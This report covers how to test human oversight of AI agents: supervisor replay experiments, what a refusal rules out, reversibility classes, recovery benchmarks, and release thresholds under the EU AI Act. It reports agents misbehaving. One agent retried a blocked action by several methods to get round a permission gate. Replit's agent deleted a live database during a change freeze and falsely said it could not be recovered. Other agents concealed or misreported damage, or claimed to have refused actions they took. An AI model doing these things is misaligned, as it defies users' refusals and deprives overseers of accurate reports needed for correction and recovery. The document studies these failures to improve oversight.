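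In one failed run, the agent paid a customer's refunds but didn't send a proper email about them. Thirteen AI models were given the whole run and the fact that it had failed, and each proposed one replacement action. Seven rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in 5 of 5 runs, compared with 1 of 5 without the change, a gain of 80 percentage points. Another model raised the last refund from €2.66 to €12.26, and the agent then succeeded in 0 of 5 runs, compared with 3 of 5 without the change, a drop of 60 points.

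In the live version, an AI supervisor watches the run without knowing how it will end. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor can let the action proceed or replace it, but can intervene only once per run. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. The net score is the average repair over all the runs, minus 5 points for each intervention.

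| Supervisor | Net score | Repair in failing runs | Failing runs with an intervention | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |

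The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run but raised the success rate by at most 46 percentage points. All five would have received nearly perfect scores on a test that counted only their objections.

The false alarms did no measurable harm. Supervisors mostly replaced a refund or email with one of their own, and the agent still finished the task. But Canale and Soulis had kept only successful runs that succeeded again at least 80% of the time when restarted, so an intervention was unlikely to make them fail. Interventions could do more harm to a run that only just succeeds.

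GPT-6.1 Sol did much better when it saw the whole failed run first, with a repair of +45.2 on the same 62 runs. In the live version, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant gap between the two.

### What replay can reveal about human supervisors

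The supervisors were all AI models, so the scores don't predict how well people would do. They made a fresh decision before each of about 17 irreversible actions per run, without getting tired or having other work. Most of the runs were failing, a far higher share than in ordinary use. A supervisor could only replace an action, while a person can explain what they want. The agents were also small models that had repeatedly failed the same tasks, and stronger models might respond to corrections differently.

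The method works just as well with human participants. A tester can save the state of a test website when a participant intervenes, then run the agent from that state five times with the participant's correction and five times without it. If the agent succeeds in 4 of 5 runs with the correction and 3 of 5 without it, the tester should give the correction little credit. Five runs with and without the correction give a very imprecise score for one participant, so the tester should average over many interventions.

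GPT-6.1 Sol's results also suggest a hypothesis to test with people, that participants who can explain a failure afterwards may not be able to prevent it during the run. If so, a study that shows people only finished, failed runs might overestimate how well they supervise.

### What a refusal rules out

Clicking "Deny" may not show the agent what the person objects to. If the agent asks to read the user's passwords file so that it can log in to the museum's website, the user may object only to it reading that file, or to any use of their account. Salerno and colleagues raise this problem after interviewing a developer whose agent stopped asking after several refusals but kept working. The developer was unsure whether it was still following the limits.

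| What the agent does next | If the user refused only that action | If the user refused any use of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the file with a different command | Violation | Violation |
| Uses a browser where the user is already logged in | Acceptable | Violation |
| Buys the tickets as a guest | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Gives up on the tickets | Needless failure | Needless failure |

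Retrying the refused action in another form is wrong on either reading, so testers can always count it as a violation. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents behind a gate that blocked forbidden requests. Agents tried to get past the gate in 5 of 90 steps, and it stopped them every time. All five cases came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. In one run, OpenCode sent seven requests using four different methods before it reported that it needed confirmation.

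The wording of a refusal may affect what the agent tries next. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs agents, warns that an agent told only "denied" may retry or look for a workaround. It recommends telling the agent who refused the action and that the action didn't happen. For strict rules, it also recommends forbidding workarounds. The guide leaves open whether models still retry a refused action in a different form. Testers can check by refusing the same action in separate runs, once with only "denied" and once with the fuller message.

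Developers can also choose how an agent responds when it is refused access. *AC4A* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may access, can instruct an agent to ask for the missing permission, look for a way around the forbidden resource, propose new permissions for the user to approve, or keep retrying until the system grants access automatically. A refusal has almost no effect under the last setting, which *AC4A* recommends only for experiments or where later auditing is enough.

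Agents may also interpret an instruction more narrowly than the user intended. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), users asked agents to cancel something, and the company offered a discount or a pause instead. The agents treated the request to cancel as a refusal of these offers only if the user had ruled them out beforehand.

When scoring a case depends on what the person meant, testers should ask them what they meant right after they click "Deny", before they see what the agent does next. Suppose that people object only to the action in 70 of 100 refusals, and to the aim behind it in the other 30. An agent that always looks for another way to achieve the aim violates the person's wishes up to 30 times. An agent that always gives up abandons up to 70 tasks that the person still wanted done. An agent that always asks what the person meant avoids both problems but adds 100 questions.

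An interface could instead offer two buttons, such as "Not this way" and "Don't use my account at all". Testers would need to count how often people press the button that doesn't match what they meant, and how often the agent disobeys the one they pressed. Clearer labels might reduce the first number, but reducing the second would require changing the agent.

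## Whether a mistake can be undone

An agent may follow a correction perfectly without undoing the damage it did before the correction arrived. If a user says "Saturday, not Sunday" after the agent has paid for Sunday tickets, the correction prevents another wrong purchase but doesn't recover the money.

### Restoration, compensation and irreversible effects

Restoration brings back the exact earlier state. For example, if the Sunday tickets are still in the basket, the user can remove them. Compensation offsets the harm but leaves a difference, as when the museum refunds the tickets but keeps a $5 fee. An effect is irreversible if neither is possible.

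Disclosing private information can't be undone, even when the user can delete the message. Suppose the agent emails a family's address and travel dates to the wrong person. Deleting the email doesn't make the recipient forget what they read, or remove copies they have saved or forwarded. A backup doesn't help either, because it only restores the sender's files. If the agent leaks a password, the user can change it, but that doesn't reverse anything a stranger has already done with the old one.

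*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model can't make an action with no exact inverse easier to undo. Only different tools or a different order of work can do that. For example, if a museum website held tickets for an hour before charging, a booking for the wrong day would be free to fix during that hour. A better model still helps by making fewer mistakes.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

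*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a November preprint from a small company called Two Much Labs, gives three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone or something saved the earlier state in full.
- The person or agent doing the restoring already has the authority to write it back, without needing anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose the agent changes "Saturday" to "Sunday" in a trip plan that several relatives can read. A log preserves the old wording, but a relative who notices the mistake can't restore it if only the plan's owner can edit the text. Correcting the plan also doesn't cancel a train ticket that a grandmother has already booked for Sunday.

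### The five Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort the actions of agents' tools into five classes, each with a suggested rule for when the agent may act:

| Class | Can someone undo it? | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to undo | Reading rows from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Yes, exactly | Saving a new version of code in Git | Act, then notify |
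| R2, compensable | Nearly, at a known and limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Only with a person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act without explicit approval |

The classes measure how hard an action is to undo, not how much harm it does. A refundable $10,000 payment could be R2, while a nonrefundable $3 ticket could be R4.

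The class also depends on the safeguards around the tool. A company that saves a copy of a private file before every edit can lower those edits to R1, but if the copy fails, the original class applies again. A backup cannot lower the class of a disclosure. Tools that the system doesn't recognise start at R4.

The rule for R1 assumes that the user learns what the agent did, which is doubtful. A user who doesn't know about an action can't choose to undo it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on incomplete search results that could omit a second matching record. In one condition, four of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. In another, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of those runs.

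### How far to trust a label

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools and assigned each one a class. Many tool makers already publish simpler labels, such as whether a tool only reads data or might destroy it. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes, the result differed from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare (25%).

The disagreement doesn't measure how often the tool makers were wrong, because the registry is itself a draft, written with AI assistance, and nobody has checked most of it against what the tools do. The makers' labels also can't express compensation, so all 13 R2 tools in the comparison were bound to differ.

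The differences would still affect users. For 20 tools, the makers' labels would let the agent act without asking where the registry requires approval. For another 41, the labels would require approval where the registry lets the agent act without asking.

In a separate check, Sufi rated 148 of the tools with AI assistance, and 75 of the ratings (51%) matched the registry. The 51% isn't an accuracy rate either. Sufi is one of the paper's two authors, saw the AI's suggestions first, and approved 139 of the ratings in batches. The rating and the registry could also both be wrong about the same tool.

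The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, although these are rare in the registry. If each class counted in proportion to its share of the registry, the match would be about 74%.

Sufi agreed with the registry on 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools, but on only 1 of the 31 tools listed in the registry as R1, or exactly restorable. He rated 15 of the other 30 compensable, 10 hard to recover and 5 irreversible. Since agents may use R1 tools without asking, testers should check each R1 label by performing the action and then undoing it.

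### Restoring a file without losing later work

Even a complete backup can do damage if someone has worked on the file since. Suppose a shared plan says "Museum on Saturday", and the agent changes it to Sunday. The user's partner then adds "Lunch at 1 p.m." further down, before the user notices the wrong day. There are three ways to restore the plan:

- **Unconditional restore** replaces the whole file with the saved copy. Saturday comes back, but the lunch disappears.
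- **Restore only if unchanged** first checks whether anyone has edited the file since the agent did. Someone has, so it stops, leaving both the lunch and the wrong day in place.
- **Three-way merge** compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It reverses what the agent changed and keeps what the partner added, so the plan says Saturday and includes lunch.

Waghmare and Sufi tried each method on four small text files, which differed only in their characters and line endings. All four files gave the same results:

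| Later edit by someone else | Unconditional restore | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Stops and keeps the later edit | Removes the mistake and keeps the later edit |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Stops and keeps the later edit | Stops and keeps the later edit |

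If testers checked only whether the file matched the saved copy, a method that always restores that copy would get a perfect score, even if it erased later edits. Testers should therefore also check whether those edits survived.

The merge is the best of the three here, but it compares text, not meaning. If the partner booked lunch for Sunday because the museum visit was listed for that day, the merge would move the visit back to Saturday and leave lunch on the wrong day. The experiment also had people and agents write one after another, so it doesn't show what happens if someone types during the restoration.

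### Exceptions in SQLite and Git

An undo command may work in ordinary cases and fail in others. If an agent creates a table in SQLite, a database that runs inside many apps, deleting the table normally restores the earlier state. But if the table numbers its rows automatically, SQLite also creates an internal table to keep count, and that table remains, empty, after the deletion. The registry therefore lists the action as compensable rather than restorable.

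A more serious problem arises if someone has added a row to the new table. Deleting the table makes the database look exactly as it did before the agent acted, but it also destroys that person's row. In the experiment, a check for later changes prevented this by blocking the deletion.

Git keeps the history of a software project as a series of saved versions, called commits. The registry rates making a commit R1, because a command called a soft reset can undo it. This worked for ordinary commits. But when the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset restored the files and the history but not the markers showing that a merge was in progress, so the next commit would not count as a merge.

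The reset can also undo the wrong person's work. When a colleague had committed after the agent, undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file stayed on disk.

Recovery can depend on the browser. Reopening a closed tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not Safari. Unsaved text in a richer editor didn't come back in any of the three. Testers should therefore try undoing mistakes in the setup users will have.

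### Repeating an action that already worked

Recovery is harder when nobody knows whether the action went through. Suppose an agent pays $1,200 to renew a subscription, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives (a lost acknowledgement). The agent sees an error and may pay again.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can recover from faults in simulated business tasks, including renewals, wire transfers and database changes. The researchers ran each task with and without a fault, using the same random seed. They calculated the recovery rate only from pairs of runs in which the fault-free run succeeded, so that an agent's inability to do a task didn't count as a failure to recover.

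The table shows the results for lost acknowledgements when the software simply retried a failed call up to three times:

| Model | Success without a fault | Recovery after a fault | Runs with a repeated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B | 84% | 43% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81% | 21% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78% | 22% | 51% |

The newer models did no better than the two Llama models, which are small and old. This probably reflects the retry rule more than the models' judgement, because the rule repeats a failed call whether or not the action went through.

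The researchers also varied when the fault happened, using the two newer models on four tasks. They compared simple retrying with three alternatives. One attached an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Another kept a local log of the agent's actions but couldn't check the service. The third looked for signs that the action had gone through before retrying.

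| Method | Recovery, fault before the change | During the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Local log | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If a fault occurs before the agent makes a change, retrying is safe because nothing has happened yet. If it occurs afterward, checking the current state before retrying prevents many repeats. A fault partway through leaves the work half done, so either stopping or starting over can be wrong. Checking first rescued only one of the four tasks with this kind of fault. In that task, the agent could see that a new cloud service already existed and finish switching to it. In a Git task, a leftover lock file blocked the agent's next attempt.

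Idempotency keys did little overall because only three of the 12 tasks in the main test used a service that recognised them. When Sah and colleagues added support for the keys to all 12, the newer models' recovery rate after a lost acknowledgement rose from 33% to 97%, with no repeated actions. This large improvement came from changing only the tools, as *Revisable by Design* would predict.

The benchmark's main weakness is that it has only 12 tasks. The main study's 5,760 runs repeat these tasks, so they provide little evidence of how agents would do on others. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 21% runs from 3% to 44%. The results by timing come from only four tasks, and the researchers added the "check, then retry" method after the main study.

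*UndoBench*, despite its name, mostly tests whether agents avoid doing something twice. Sah and colleagues left out methods that restore a saved state or take a compensating action, partly because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote payment service.

People can make the same mistake as the agents. A user who sees "Payment failed" may tell the agent to try again, and the agent will follow that instruction. Testers should include some payments that went through despite the error message, and count how many users check for an order before asking the agent to retry.

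### When the agent is wrong about recovery

In July 2025, an AI agent wrongly told its user that a deletion was permanent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

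The agent said a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, wouldn't work. According to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*, the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin then found that the rollback did work. SaaStr later wrote that the false claim had nearly prevented the recovery.

TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. But The Stack found that Replit's public quick-start guide already explained that a rollback covers database changes. The guide also warned that a rollback discards everything since the saved state, including the user's own edits, so it has the same weakness as an unconditional restore.

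Most details of the conversation come from Lemkin's own posts, and he didn't publish all of it. But Masad confirmed that the database was deleted and that Replit had backups. Some later accounts get the outcome wrong. For example, the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes the data loss as permanent.

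Agents can also make the damage seem smaller than it is. Zhong and colleagues analysed public reports of file damage and leaks. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. One false account included invented recovery steps. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

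Among the reports that made clear whether the harm could be undone, it was permanent in 40%, easy to reverse in 31%, and reversible with considerable effort in the rest. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they quickly recovered, so the true share of permanent harm is probably lower.

An agent's changes are safer if software records them and keeps them reversible until the user has seen them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent which files changed after each command. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation.

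The agent, Claude Code, noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. In the other three, it mistook damage such as the deletion of a source code folder for normal behaviour. The changes were still waiting for the user's approval, but the experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show how many users would have rejected them. YoloFS also can't make an agent forget a password it has read, so it asks the user before allowing access to sensitive files.

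### A recovery drill

Testers will probably have to design their own test of recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works, mostly on agents that keep information between sessions, and found much more research on storing and retrieving that information than on recovery.

In a recovery drill, participants plan a family trip with an agent, using test copies of the email, ticket and file services. The agent makes only one mistake per participant, so that nobody is already on the alert from an earlier one.

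| Planted mistake | Best possible recovery | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the day in a shared plan, which a partner then edits | Restoration | The right day is back and the partner's edits are still there |
| Buys tickets for the wrong day | Compensation | The refund, the fee and the new tickets |
| Emails the family's address to a stranger | None | Whether the participant thinks deleting the email solved the problem |
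| Deletes a photo folder and says that recovery is impossible | Restoration from a backup | The old photos are back and newer ones are still there |
| Reports a failed payment that went through | Nothing to undo unless someone pays again | The museum charged the family once |

**Time to notice** is the time from the mistake to the participant's first sign of noticing it, such as a message to the agent. Participants who never notice count as slower than everyone who does. Deadlines matter because a refund that expires after 24 hours doesn't help someone who notices after two days.

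**Time to restore** runs from when a person notices the mistake until the service has recovered as fully as possible. It can be measured only for people who notice the mistake, and they may also be the most skilled at repairs. The tester should therefore tell a separate group about the mistake at a fixed moment and time their repairs. The repair includes stopping the agent, which could otherwise keep making changes.

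The tester measures **lost work** by comparing the result of the recovery with a copy in which the partner made the same edits but the agent never made its mistake. If the partner added ten lines and seven remain after the recovery, the lost work is three lines.

Some effects of a mistake can remain after a repair, such as fees, duplicate charges and information that strangers have read. The tester checks for them in the services and the recipients' inboxes rather than relying on the agent's report. The agent should also keep running for a while after the repair, because if a rollback erased its record of a payment, it could pay again.

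The drill should also measure whether people can predict which actions can be undone, because they use these predictions to decide how closely to supervise. If they mistake an irreversible action for a reversible one, they will supervise it too loosely. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally and An (2026) gave 20 students everyday tasks to do with an agent. The students allowed it wide freedom on low-stakes tasks but wanted to confirm irreversible actions that other people would see. Salerno and colleagues also found that software practitioners care whether they can undo an action when they decide on permissions.

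When the agent asks for approval, the tester asks the participant, "If this turns out to be wrong, could you put everything back?" The possible answers are "yes, completely", "yes, but with some loss or effort" and "no". The question may make people more careful, so only half of the participants should get it. Participants will find it hard to answer when an approval request hides the action's effects, and it is useful to find such requests before release.

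Testers should report the two kinds of wrong prediction separately. Someone who thinks a permanent action is reversible may approve it too readily, and someone who thinks a reversible action is permanent may not try to undo it.

For the deleted photos, the tester can also vary what the agent says about recovery. Suppose the backup works in 99% of technical tests, and 80% of participants notice the deletion before the backup expires. If the agent says that recovery is impossible, perhaps 60% of those who noticed try anyway, and about 48% of all participants get their photos back. If the agent correctly points them to the backup, perhaps 95% of those who noticed try, and about 75% of all participants get their photos back. A technical test of the backup alone would not show this difference, because the backup is equally reliable in both groups.

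## Using the results to decide on release

A catch rate of 60% may be enough for an agent that sorts photos but far too low for one that pays invoices. The decision to release an agent also depends on how often it makes each kind of mistake, how much harm the mistake does, and what else could stop or reverse it.

### Setting a limit for each harmful action

The team first lists the harmful things the agent could do and sets the highest rate it would accept for each. It should do this before anyone sees the results, because people find it easy to accept a rate the product has already achieved. The team then decides which control to rely on most for each harm.

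Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices for small firms. The limits here are invented:

| Harmful action | Limit per 100,000 payments | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a stranger's account | 1 | Fixed restriction: the agent can pay only suppliers on a list it can't edit |
| Pays the same invoice twice | 5 | Automatic check: the payment service refuses a repeated invoice number |
| Pays for goods that never arrived, and the firm never gets the money back | 30 | Human review: staff often know what arrived |
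| Records a payment under the wrong budget | 1,000 | Easy recovery: staff can change the label later |

To set a limit, the team could start with how often the firm's own staff make the same mistake without the agent. The team can also work out what the limit would cost. If the average loss is $500, a limit of 30 losses in 100,000 payments would cost 15 cents per payment. An average loss of $500 doesn't rule out a single ruinous one, so the team might also stop the agent from paying more than $5,000 at once.

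Human review would be a poor main control for payments to strangers. Even if nothing went wrong in testing, the team would need about 300,000 trials to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, and no test with people will be that large. It is easier to block payments to strangers' accounts and confirm that the payment service rejects every attempt, though someone then has to add each new supplier by hand.

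### A worked example

The team runs two tests to see whether the agent meets the limit for undelivered goods. In the first, the agent makes 5,000 payments in a test environment and wrongly pays for undelivered goods in 10 of them (0.2%). In the second, 100 people each review a long run of payments that contains one such error. Sixty reject the wrong payment. Of the 40 who approve it, 30 later notice and recover the money, and 10 never do.

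So 10% of the agent's wrong payments end in a loss, and the expected rate is 0.2% × 10%, or 20 losses per 100,000 payments. This is below the limit of 30, but it rests on very few failures. To get an approximate 95% range, the team divides and multiplies the estimate by:

factor = exp(1.96 × √[(1 − p₁)/k₁ + (1 − p₂)/k₂])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the measured rates, 0.002 and 0.10, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of failures used to calculate them, both 10. The factor is about 2.35, which gives a range of 9 to 47. The true rate could easily be above 30, so the team hasn't shown that the agent is good enough.

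More testing would narrow the range only slowly. Even if the estimate stayed at 20, both tests would have to be about four and a half times as large to bring the top of the range down to 30.

The team instead improves the product by adding an automatic check that compares each invoice with the firm's delivery records. The check blocks 75 of 100 wrong payments modelled on the agent's mistakes. People may find the remaining errors harder to spot, just as Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands that its classifier had missed. The team therefore tests 100 new people on errors that get past the check. Fifty reject the wrong payment, 34 approve it but recover the money, and 16 approve it and lose the money.

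| Controls | Losses per 100,000 payments | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Human review and recovery | 20 | 9 to 47 |
| Automatic check, human review and recovery | 8 | 3 to 18 |
| Automatic check and recovery, without human review | 16 | 7 to 36 |

Only all three controls together keep the whole range below 30. The last row assumes that people would recover the money 34 times out of 50, as those who approved the wrong payment did in the test. It shows that the release depends on reviewers, because without them the expected losses double and the agent might exceed the limit.

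These ranges account only for chance, not for the possibility that real reviewers will be busier or see fewer errors than the participants did. The team should therefore also check how much worse reviewers could do before the decision changed. If reviewers caught 25% of the errors that get past the check instead of 50%, and recovered money as often as before, the estimate would be 12 and the top of the range about 26, so the agent would still meet the limit.

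The controls also do some harm by delaying sound payments. If the check blocks 1% of sound payments and reviewers reject 2% of the rest, about 3,000 payments in 100,000 will be late. The team needs a limit for late payments too.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The human oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act cover only high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. They would apply to an agent that decides who gets a loan, but probably not to one that pays a small firm's invoices.

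The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page obliges the provider to enable the people who oversee a system to do several things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each corresponds to something a team can test:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What a test could measure |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and interpret its output | Whether people can predict the agent's actions |
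| Remain aware of automation bias | The catch rate for planted errors |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Whether corrections take effect and people can undo mistakes |
| Stop the system in a safe state | What the agent still does after the stop, and what it leaves half done |

The duty on automation bias is weaker than the accompanying test, because a person can be aware of a tendency to trust the system too much and still do so. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their aid could be wrong, but they still trusted it too much.

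None of these rules apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, according to the European Commission's timeline and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

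Article 14 doesn't mention a test with users, but the rules on risk management come closer to requiring one. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test a high-risk system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand. These tests must ensure that the system meets the requirements of the section that contains Article 14, and the provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable.

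One could read this as a duty to measure how well people oversee the system, but Article 9 doesn't say that people have to take part in the tests, and it makes testing in real-world conditions optional. So a provider could argue that clear instructions, training and a working stop button are enough.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) warns that without concrete standards, almost any design could count as compliant, and companies could justify whatever they had built after the fact. It also recognises that experiments take money and expertise, that their results may not apply to other settings, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat them. One compromise it suggests is to start with a checklist and add an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. For an agent whose safety depends on a person's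 approval, the checklist would nearly always be inconclusive, so an experiment would be needed.

More concrete standards are being drafted. A draft European standard on human oversight, listed by the German standards body DIN as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause titled "Testing for automation bias", but the published table of contents doesn't show whether that test has to involve real users. DIN's deadline for public comments on the draft was 7 October 2026. An international draft, DIN's *Information technology* (2025), also offers guidance on human oversight. The European Commission describes standards under the Act as voluntary but "decisive for legal certainty", so a clear requirement to test with users would probably have a lot of influence.

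The most specific official advice comes from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025). Its non-binding guide suggests a "forced error" mode, in which a system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test the people who will oversee it. For an insulin pump, the system would propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor would have to mark it as wrong and enter the right one. This tests whether doctors can correct errors as well as notice them. The guide sets no minimum score and doesn't specify how many doctors to test.

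### How makers of medical devices test users

The US Food and Drug Administration already expects many medical devices to be tested with users. Its 2016 guidance on human factors covers devices whose misuse could cause serious harm. Before release, people who represent the intended users, such as nurses or patients, try the final design under realistic conditions. They carry out every task where a mistake could cause serious harm. Researchers record errors and near misses, then interview the participants about what went wrong.

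The FDA recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. If a screen misleads 10% of users, a test with 15 people has a 79% chance of revealing the problem. But a test of this size gives only a rough estimate of how common an error is. Even if nobody in the test makes the error, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

This suits the FDA's purpose of finding faults in the design. There is no numerical pass mark, but the manufacturer has to explain each serious error and consider whether a design change would reduce the risk.

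Teams that build agents could use this approach as a first stage. A test with fifteen bookkeepers might be enough to reveal that the approval screen hides the delivery date. The team could then fix the screen and measure the catch rate with a larger group. The approach doesn't carry over completely, because a manufacturer can list nearly everything a user needs to do with an insulin pump, while an agent may take actions that nobody listed and may change every few months.

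### A written test plan for financial services

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard document for recording what a company claims about an agent and how it tested the claim. It applies to one deployed system, with its particular model, tools, permissions and settings. The scope of the claim for a deployment D is:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

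T is how much the agent does on its own, from 0 to 4. O is the setting it works in, A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. If the agent goes outside any of these, the claim no longer holds.

Hsu and colleagues give the example of a bank's agent that handles payments needing special attention. At T2, it can carry out multi-step tasks, but a person approves every important action. It may read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but software blocks it from moving money or contacting customers.

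These parts of the claim determine the tests, which have to cover routine work, cases at the edge of the agent's scope, attempts to provoke forbidden actions, failing tools and slow handovers to a person. The company also sets floors, conditions the agent must meet however well it does on average. For another example agent, which investigates possible financial crime, one floor is that it never invents facts in a report.

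Under the plan, a system set up to ask for approval counts as T2 only if there is evidence that people really review its requests. If the log shows that they approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the system as T3, the level for agents that do the whole task and ask for help only when unsure. The bank would then have to justify a more autonomous agent than it thought it had.

The bank judges this by recording how long people take to approve requests and how often they edit or reject them, and by checking whether each request shows what the action will affect. Because these records are weak evidence on their own, the bank also plants harmless errors, which software blocks before they take effect. For T3 agents, it measures the handover instead, including how long people take to respond and how long they need to take control competently.

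A profile also shows who did the testing. At Level 1 the company only describes the system, at Level 2 it runs the tests itself, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs them. Each part of the claim has its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of them, so a bank that has never tested its reviewers can't make up for that with an independent test of its software restrictions.

The proposal, a working draft from September 2026, doesn't set a minimum catch rate. The next step is to try the profiles on real systems. The most important question about the method is whether people's responses to planted errors predict how they respond to unusual cases in real work, and Hsu and colleagues don't answer it.

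### What developers' own tests can show

AI developers often publish system cards, which report tests of a model or product. Hsu and colleagues accept a good result in a system card as evidence for a profile, but they call it "never a substitute" for testing the deployed system, because the developer chose the tasks and conditions.

Claims that depend on human review also call for caution if the developer tested only the agent. Suppose a system card reports that an agent asks for confirmation before 95% of risky purchases. If people approve 40% of the wrong purchases when asked, the requests stop only 57% of them (0.95 × 0.60). A buyer can't calculate this from the card, because it doesn't include people's approval rate.

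Anthropic tested people in its experiment with Claude Code. But a team deciding whether to rely on human review would also need a test with its own staff, evidence on whether people can undo the damage, and the false rejection rate, which Anthropic didn't publish.

### The case against relying on tests before release

Mitchell and colleagues object that no test before release can cover an agent built for open-ended work. Such an agent doesn't need step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list everything it might do or every way it might fail. Testing long sequences of actions is also expensive, and they think most companies that deploy agents couldn't afford reliable coverage. They therefore want people to supervise agents while the agents work.

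They also expect supervisors' skills to fade with long use of an agent, because someone who no longer does the underlying work has fewer occasions to look for evidence or doubt an answer. A beginner who always uses an agent may never learn to do the work. In the payments example, a bookkeeper who hasn't matched an invoice to a delivery note for a year may be slower to notice when the two differ. A one-day test with experienced bookkeepers can't detect these long-term effects.

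If developers train agents on users' approvals, they may create a feedback loop. Tired reviewers who accept any fluent summary would reward agents for writing fluent summaries, and the agents would become easier to approve without becoming more reliable. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but don't show that it has happened.

A good result is evidence only about the conditions tested. If people catch 90% of planted errors, that shows how well reviewers whose skills are still fresh catch errors of those kinds. A bad result can inform the decision even if the test doesn't cover every kind of error. If most reviewers approve payments for goods that never arrived, the team knows it can't rely on them to catch that error, whatever else the agent might do.

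The first half of the objection also makes it more important to test reviewers. If no one can foresee all of an agent's mistakes, more depends on reviewers to notice the unexpected ones, and it would be odd to rely on them without checking whether they can. Tests can include some kinds of errors that participants haven't seen in training, though somebody will still have thought of them.

Fixed restrictions and recovery are safer than review for errors that nobody thought of. A $5,000 cap limits the loss from any single payment, no matter why the payment was wrong. A company that takes the objection seriously could therefore start with a low cap and raise it as it gathers evidence from real use.

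### Testing after release

Reviewers' loss of skill is a reason to keep testing after release. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors in live work, and giving reviewers a break, a different task or retraining when they miss too many. They also suggest that reviewers regularly do the underlying job without AI. A bookkeeper might handle one day's invoices a month by hand, which would also show whether their own accuracy is falling.

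AESIA, by contrast, would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a planted error in live work could cause a real one. The danger is smaller if separate software blocks the planted payment even when the reviewer approves it, as in the plan by Hsu and colleagues. The system should also tell the reviewer immediately that the error was a test. Otherwise, a reviewer who spots it may call the supplier to complain about goods that did arrive. For actions that software can't reliably block, such as phone calls, a realistic copy of the system is a better place to test.

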